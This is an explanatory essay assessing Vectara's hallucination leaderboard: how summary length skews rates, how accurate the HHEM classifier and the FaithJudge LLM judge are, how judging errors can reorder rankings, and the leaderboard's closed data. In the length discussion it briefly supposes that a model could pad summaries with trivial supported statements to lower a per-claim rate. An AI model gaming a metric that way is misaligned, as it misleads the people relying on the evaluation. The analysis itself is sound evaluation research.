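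By August 2025 most models on Vectara's list averaged between 60 and 120 words, so length mattered less for most comparisons. One exception was the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview, which averaged 202 words and had a rate of 16.1%. Qwen2.5-32B, which Vectara used as its non-reasoning counterpart, averaged 68 words and had a rate of 3.0%. Adjusting for length in the same way reduces QwQ's rate from more than five times Qwen2.5's to about twice.

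Length does not explain DeepSeek-R1's result. Its summaries averaged 77 words, fewer than V3's 88. A later version, R1-0528, averaged 139 words per summary but had a hallucination rate of only 7.7%.

Counting whole summaries is still reasonable for someone who needs to know whether a summary is safe to use without checking. A model could lower a per-claim rate by padding its summaries with trivial statements that the source clearly supports. Vectara publishes average summary lengths beside the rates, so readers can at least roughly adjust for length.

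The adjustment matters more on the relaunched test, where longer articles allow longer summaries. A 3,000-word article allows a summary of up to 600 words, or about 40 claims at 15 words each. With the same 1% error rate per claim, a model that used all 600 words would fail on a third of such articles. Vectara found higher hallucination rates on longer articles. In FaithBench, where the articles are much shorter, some models did worse on the shorter ones, often because they added outside information. Part of the rise on long articles may therefore come from longer summaries rather than from greater difficulty in staying faithful to a long text.

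## How far one classifier can be trusted as the judge

HHEM, the classifier that decides which summaries count as hallucinated, is itself a language model and makes mistakes. When the leaderboard launched, James Zou, a computer scientist at Stanford, said the detector "could be fooled — or hallucinate itself". He was quoted in Cade Metz's *Chatbots May ‘Hallucinate’ More Often Than Many Realize*, a New York Times report that DT Next reprinted as *Beware*.

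Vectara defends using a classifier as the judge in its leaderboard documentation. It argues that human graders could not keep up with new models, and that detecting hallucinations is easier than building a model that never produces them. It also says a classifier can replace human graders as long as its verdicts correlate highly with theirs.

The argument about human graders is sound. FaithBench needed eleven people to label 750 summaries, while 100 models summarizing 7,700 articles produce 770,000. Detection is also plausibly the easier task, but that doesn't show how well HHEM does it. The reply therefore depends on how closely HHEM agrees with human judgement, which several teams have measured.

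### Accuracy on human-labelled summaries

The usual measure of a detector is balanced accuracy, the average of its sensitivity (the share of hallucinated summaries it flags) and its specificity (the share of faithful summaries it passes). Guessing gives 50%.

In its launch post, Vectara reported a balanced accuracy of 76.4% for HHEM-1.0 on SummaC, a collection of labelled summaries. Four rival detectors, including AlignScore, scored between 72.1% and 74.5%. Vectara tested the rivals itself because it could not reproduce the much higher scores that AlignScore's developers had claimed. Vectara called HHEM "highly accurate" but acknowledged that it was sometimes wrong.

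That result is weaker evidence about the leaderboard than it seems. Vectara tuned the cut-off score separately for each dataset in SummaC, whereas the leaderboard uses 0.5 throughout. The summaries in SummaC also came mostly from models older than ChatGPT. Tamber and colleagues later tested the open versions of HHEM on four collections, three of which contain summaries by newer models. The table gives balanced accuracy for detectors given the whole summary at once. Bespoke-MiniCheck is another trained detector, and GPT-4o is an LLM judge.

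| Detector | AggreFact (older models) | RAGTruth | TofuEval | FaithBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-1.0-Open | 78.9% | 53.4% | 56.5% | 50.5% |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 76.6% | 64.4% | 69.4% | 52.6% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck | 79.9% | 79.4% | 78.8% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o | 80.4% | 85.1% | 81.6% | 62.5% |

HHEM-1.0 did well on the older summaries but did little better than guessing on RAGTruth. The RAGTruth summaries came from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, three sizes of Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, all among the eleven models on Vectara's first list. The classifier's limit of 512 tokens may have contributed to its poor result on RAGTruth.

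HHEM-2.1-Open was clearly better on the newer summaries, but it still trailed the two larger detectors on all four collections, even though its training data included part of RAGTruth. It has only 110 million parameters, compared with 7 billion for Bespoke-MiniCheck. Splitting each summary into separate claims before scoring raised its result on FaithBench to 66.7% but lowered it on TofuEval to 60.9%, so splitting does not help on every collection.

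### Why FaithBench makes detectors look worse

HHEM's 52.6% on FaithBench is its most damaging figure but also its least representative. Bao and colleagues wanted difficult cases, since detectors already catch the obvious ones. They ran five detectors on summaries from the old leaderboard: HHEM-2.1-Open, Google's True-NLI and TrueTeacher, and GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 as LLM judges. They counted a summary as challenging if the detectors disagreed about it, and kept the 115 articles for which at least seven of the ten summaries were challenging. After they removed articles that needed specialist sports knowledge or contained stray captions and advertisements, 75 remained.

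This selection almost guarantees low accuracy. If five detectors split three to two over a summary, either two or three of them are wrong, so their average accuracy on such summaries must be between 40% and 60%. HHEM was one of the five, and its error rate on ordinary summaries is probably well below what FaithBench suggests. But detectors that played no part in the selection also scored poorly. The best of them, which used GPT-4o to check each claim separately, reached only 62.3% under the original FaithBench scoring.

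FaithBench is more useful for showing what kind of mistake detectors make. Bao and colleagues broke down the errors of thirteen detectors, and for nine of them, more than 70% of the mistakes were unwanted hallucinations that the detector passed as consistent. HHEM-2.1-Open fits this pattern. Tamber and colleagues tested it on 396 unwanted and 203 consistent summaries, and its balanced accuracy and F1 score (a second measure of accuracy) imply that it flagged only about 8% of the unwanted summaries and about 3% of the consistent ones.

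Vectara's human review of 50 pairs of DeepSeek summaries also suggests that HHEM misses hallucinations. HHEM's rate of agreement with the reviewers implies that it had flagged at least 40 of R1's summaries, and therefore at most 10 of V3's. Yet the reviewers found hallucinations in 19 of V3's, so HHEM had passed at least 9 of those summaries. Some of the missed hallucinations may have been benign, and R1 had hallucinated on most of the articles, so a random sample would probably contain fewer misses.

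### The commercial version

All the HHEM results in the table are for the open versions. Tamber and colleagues say the old leaderboard used HHEM-2.1-Open for scoring, although the GitHub page of August 2025 omits the word "Open". If they are right, the weak results for the open version apply directly to the old rates. Those results don't establish how accurate the current rates are, because the current rates come from the commercial model.

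The commercial versions appear to be better than the open one. On FaithBench the difference was small: under Bao and colleagues' scoring, the commercial HHEM-2.1 got 55.3% and the open version got 52.0%. Vectara reports a larger advantage for HHEM-2.3, the current scorer. On RAGTruth's news summaries, HHEM-2.3 caught at least 75.8% of hallucinated summaries at every article length tested, while the open version never caught more than 37.7%. The table gives balanced accuracy on two parts of TofuEval, which Vectara split at 4,608 characters, or roughly 750 words.

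| Source texts | HHEM-2.1-Open | HHEM-2.3 |
|---|---|---|
| MediaSum, shorter | 71.6% | 78.5% |
| MediaSum, longer | 62.6% | 78.2% |
| MeetingBank, shorter | 63.4% | 77.9% |
| MeetingBank, longer | 78.6% | 86.0% |

For MeetingBank, Vectara also gives HHEM-2.3's sensitivity, which was 58.6% on the shorter texts and 73.2% on the longer ones. Its specificity must then have been about 97% and 99%, respectively. So it rarely flagged a faithful summary as hallucinated, but it missed about 41% of the hallucinated ones on the shorter texts and 27% on the longer ones.

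These figures come from Vectara, which sells HHEM-2.3, and no independent team appears to have published an accuracy figure for it. The published comparison also has gaps in the areas where the relaunched test is hardest. It has no separate result for texts close in length to the test's longest articles, and it leaves out most of the specialist subjects in the new collection.

Research on similar tools gives some reason for caution about unfamiliar material. *Real-World Summarization* (Schmidtová, Dusek and Mahamood, 2025) compared ways of checking short hotel descriptions against the data behind them. Counting shared words had a correlation of 0.63 with human judgements and often did better than more complex methods on text from outside those methods' usual domain. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) tested five leading automatic checkers on eleven datasets and found that their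 results conflicted and that they often misestimated how accurate a system was.

### How judging errors change a ranking

A fallible judge can still rank models correctly. The published rate depends on the true rate and on both kinds of error:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

The first part is the hallucinated summaries that the judge catches. The second is the faithful ones that it flags by mistake.

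If the judge does better than guessing and its sensitivity and specificity are the same for every model, a model with a higher true hallucination rate will also have a higher observed rate, but the differences between models will look smaller than they are. The observed difference equals the true difference multiplied by twice the judge's balanced accuracy minus one. HHEM-2.1-Open's balanced accuracy on RAGTruth was 64.4%, and at that level a true difference of 10 percentage points would appear as about 3.

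The ranking of models can change when the judge's error rates differ between them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the judge catches 70% of the hallucinated summaries from each of two models. Model A has a true hallucination rate of 2%, but it paraphrases heavily, so the judge passes only 95% of its faithful summaries. Model B has a true rate of 4% but stays closer to the source's wording, so the judge passes 97% of its faithful summaries. The measured rates would be about 6.3% for A and 5.7% for B, which ranks A as the worse model.

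| Per 1,000 summaries | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 20 | 40 |
| Hallucinated and flagged | 14 | 28 |
| Faithful but flagged | 49 | 29 |
| Observed rate | 6.3% | 5.7% |

Model A hallucinates half as often as the other model but ranks below it. Most of the summaries the classifier flags for Model A are false alarms, because Model A writes so many faithful summaries that even the small share wrongly flagged outnumber the real hallucinations.

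False alarms were rarer than this for the best models on the August 2025 list. The lowest published rate was 0.6%, so HHEM cannot have wrongly flagged much more than 0.6% of that model's faithful summaries. The published rates put no such limit on missed hallucinations, which can also reverse the order of two models. In another invented example, with no false alarms, a model with a true rate of 3% would show 2.1% if HHEM caught 70% of its hallucinations, while a model with a true rate of 5% would show 2.0% if HHEM caught only 40%. Nobody has published HHEM's sensitivity for each model on the leaderboard, so the size of this effect is unknown, but it matters most among closely ranked models.

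### FaithJudge

Vectara's staff have responded to HHEM's weaknesses with FaithJudge, which uses an LLM as the judge. Vectara had earlier argued against LLM judges, when it released HHEM-2.1. It said that they were slow and expensive, that one language model judging another could create an "echo chamber", and that an update to the judge could change its verdicts. Using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with the same prompt as the RAGTruth paper, Vectara had also gotten very different results from the paper's.

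FaithJudge starts with an article for which people have already labelled several summaries. It gives the judge the article and those summaries, with each suspect phrase marked, labelled and linked to the relevant part of the source. The judge then assesses whether a new summary of the same article is consistent with it. The labelled examples show the judge which details of that article models tend to get wrong.

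Tamber and colleagues tested this on FaithBench by hiding the labels of one summary at a time and giving the judge the other nine summaries of the same article as examples. OpenAI's o3-mini, at its high reasoning setting, reached a balanced accuracy of 84.0% with the examples and 68.8% without them. This test left out benign and questionable summaries. When those were included and counted as hallucinated, on the slightly smaller set of articles used for the FaithJudge leaderboard, accuracy was 77.6%.

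An example from Tamber and colleagues' conference poster shows how fine the distinctions can be. A news story described a chemical made at a Chinese plant as "reportedly carcinogenic", and Grok-3's summary dropped "reportedly". FaithJudge reasonably flagged this, because the summary presented a reported claim as fact. It also flagged the statement that the plant "was relocated from Xiamen", since the plant had only been planned for that city. The second flag is more debatable, because the story says that a backlash led the local government "to relocate the factory".

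FaithJudge's ranking of ten models was also closer to the human ranking than the HHEM leaderboard's was. Tamber and colleagues found that, of the 45 possible pairs of models, FaithJudge ordered 6 differently from the human labels, while the HHEM leaderboard ordered 16 differently. A random ranking would differ on about 22.

The figure of 16 depends on which rankings are compared. In the table that Bao and colleagues published for the same ten models, the leaderboard's order differs from the human order on only 5 pairs when all three kinds of hallucination count. Bao and colleagues gave each summary the worst label that any annotator chose, while Tamber and colleagues used the worst label that a majority supported. The two teams may also have used different editions of the leaderboard. HHEM ranked the models about as well in Bao and colleagues' comparison as FaithJudge did in Tamber and colleagues'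 comparison.

A detector close to guessing on FaithBench can still rank models this well because the leaderboard uses hundreds of articles, most of them easier than FaithBench's, and random errors partly cancel out over so many. But averaging does not remove errors that consistently favour one model.

FaithJudge missed 74 of the 396 unwanted summaries in FaithBench (about 19%) and wrongly flagged 27 of the 203 consistent ones (about 13%). It flagged too few summaries from Command-R, Mistral and Qwen in particular, and such uneven errors can distort a ranking.

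Its rates also depend heavily on which model judges. Tamber and colleagues had three models judge their own and one another's 511 responses.

| Judge | Gemini 2.0 Flash's rate | o3-mini's rate | Llama 4 Maverick's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 10.2% | 12.5% | 20.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.1% | 5.7% | 14.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.9% | 18.4% | 21.5% |

The judges' rankings differed only in the order of the top two models, and no judge ranked itself above a model that the others ranked above it. But o3-mini's hallucination rate was more than three times as high when Llama was the judge as when Gemini was.

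FACTS Grounding, the Google test, spreads this risk across several judges. Its original version combined verdicts from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are made by different companies. This reduces the influence of a preference for one company's style, though the judges may still share blind spots. Combining judges had mixed results for FaithJudge. A vote among three models raised accuracy from 77.6% to 79.1% on the leaderboard's FaithBench articles, but in an earlier test, groups of judges did worse than o3-mini alone. Tamber and colleagues kept a single judge to save computing costs.

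A more basic limit is that FaithJudge works only on articles whose summaries people have already labelled. Its leaderboard covers 72 articles from FaithBench and 439 sources from RAGTruth. Extending it to the 7,700 articles in the relaunched test would mean labelling several summaries of each. That may be why Vectara kept HHEM as the judge there, although its own researchers had published a method that agreed better with people. Speed is another likely reason. Vectara once reported that a check took 0.6 seconds with HHEM-2.1 and up to 35 seconds with an LLM-based method using GPT-4. At those speeds, checking 770,000 summaries one at a time would take about five days with HHEM-2.1 and up to about ten months with the GPT-4 method.

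### Closed data and commercial interest

In 2023 outsiders could check most of the leaderboard because Vectara published the articles, the summaries and the classifier. Anyone could rerun the scoring, or read the flagged summaries and dispute the classifier's verdicts. Vectara now keeps the articles private and uses its commercial classifier.

Keeping the articles private prevents developers from training a model on the test, but it also prevents outsiders from reproducing a rate or looking for a pattern in the errors. The classifier is less closed than the data, since anyone can pay to run HHEM-2.3 on their own labelled summaries. That would measure its accuracy on those summaries but not on Vectara's.

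Secrecy matters more when the publisher has a stake in the results. At launch, Vectara announced that it would add hallucination scores to its platform and develop summarizing models with lower rates than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It later ranked one of its own models with its own classifier. High rates for other companies' models also help Vectara sell its detection and correction software, which it recommends at the end of the relaunch post.

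There is no evidence that Vectara has adjusted the scores in its own favour, and some evidence that it is candid about HHEM's weaknesses. Most of the figures that count against HHEM come from papers by Vectara's staff, who list "our own HHEM model" among the detectors with limited effectiveness. But those papers test open or older versions of HHEM on old articles, not the classifier and article collection used for the current ranking.

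Vectara could check the current ranking against human labels without releasing the articles. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) used 540 model outputs, labelled by hand with the models' names and the judge's scores hidden, to adjust the instructions to an LLM judge, and then measured the judge's agreement with people on 108 further outputs. Labelling a similar sample from the relaunched leaderboard, with both flagged and unflagged summaries from each of several models, would show whether HHEM misses more hallucinations from some models than from others. An outside group could do the labelling under a confidentiality agreement.
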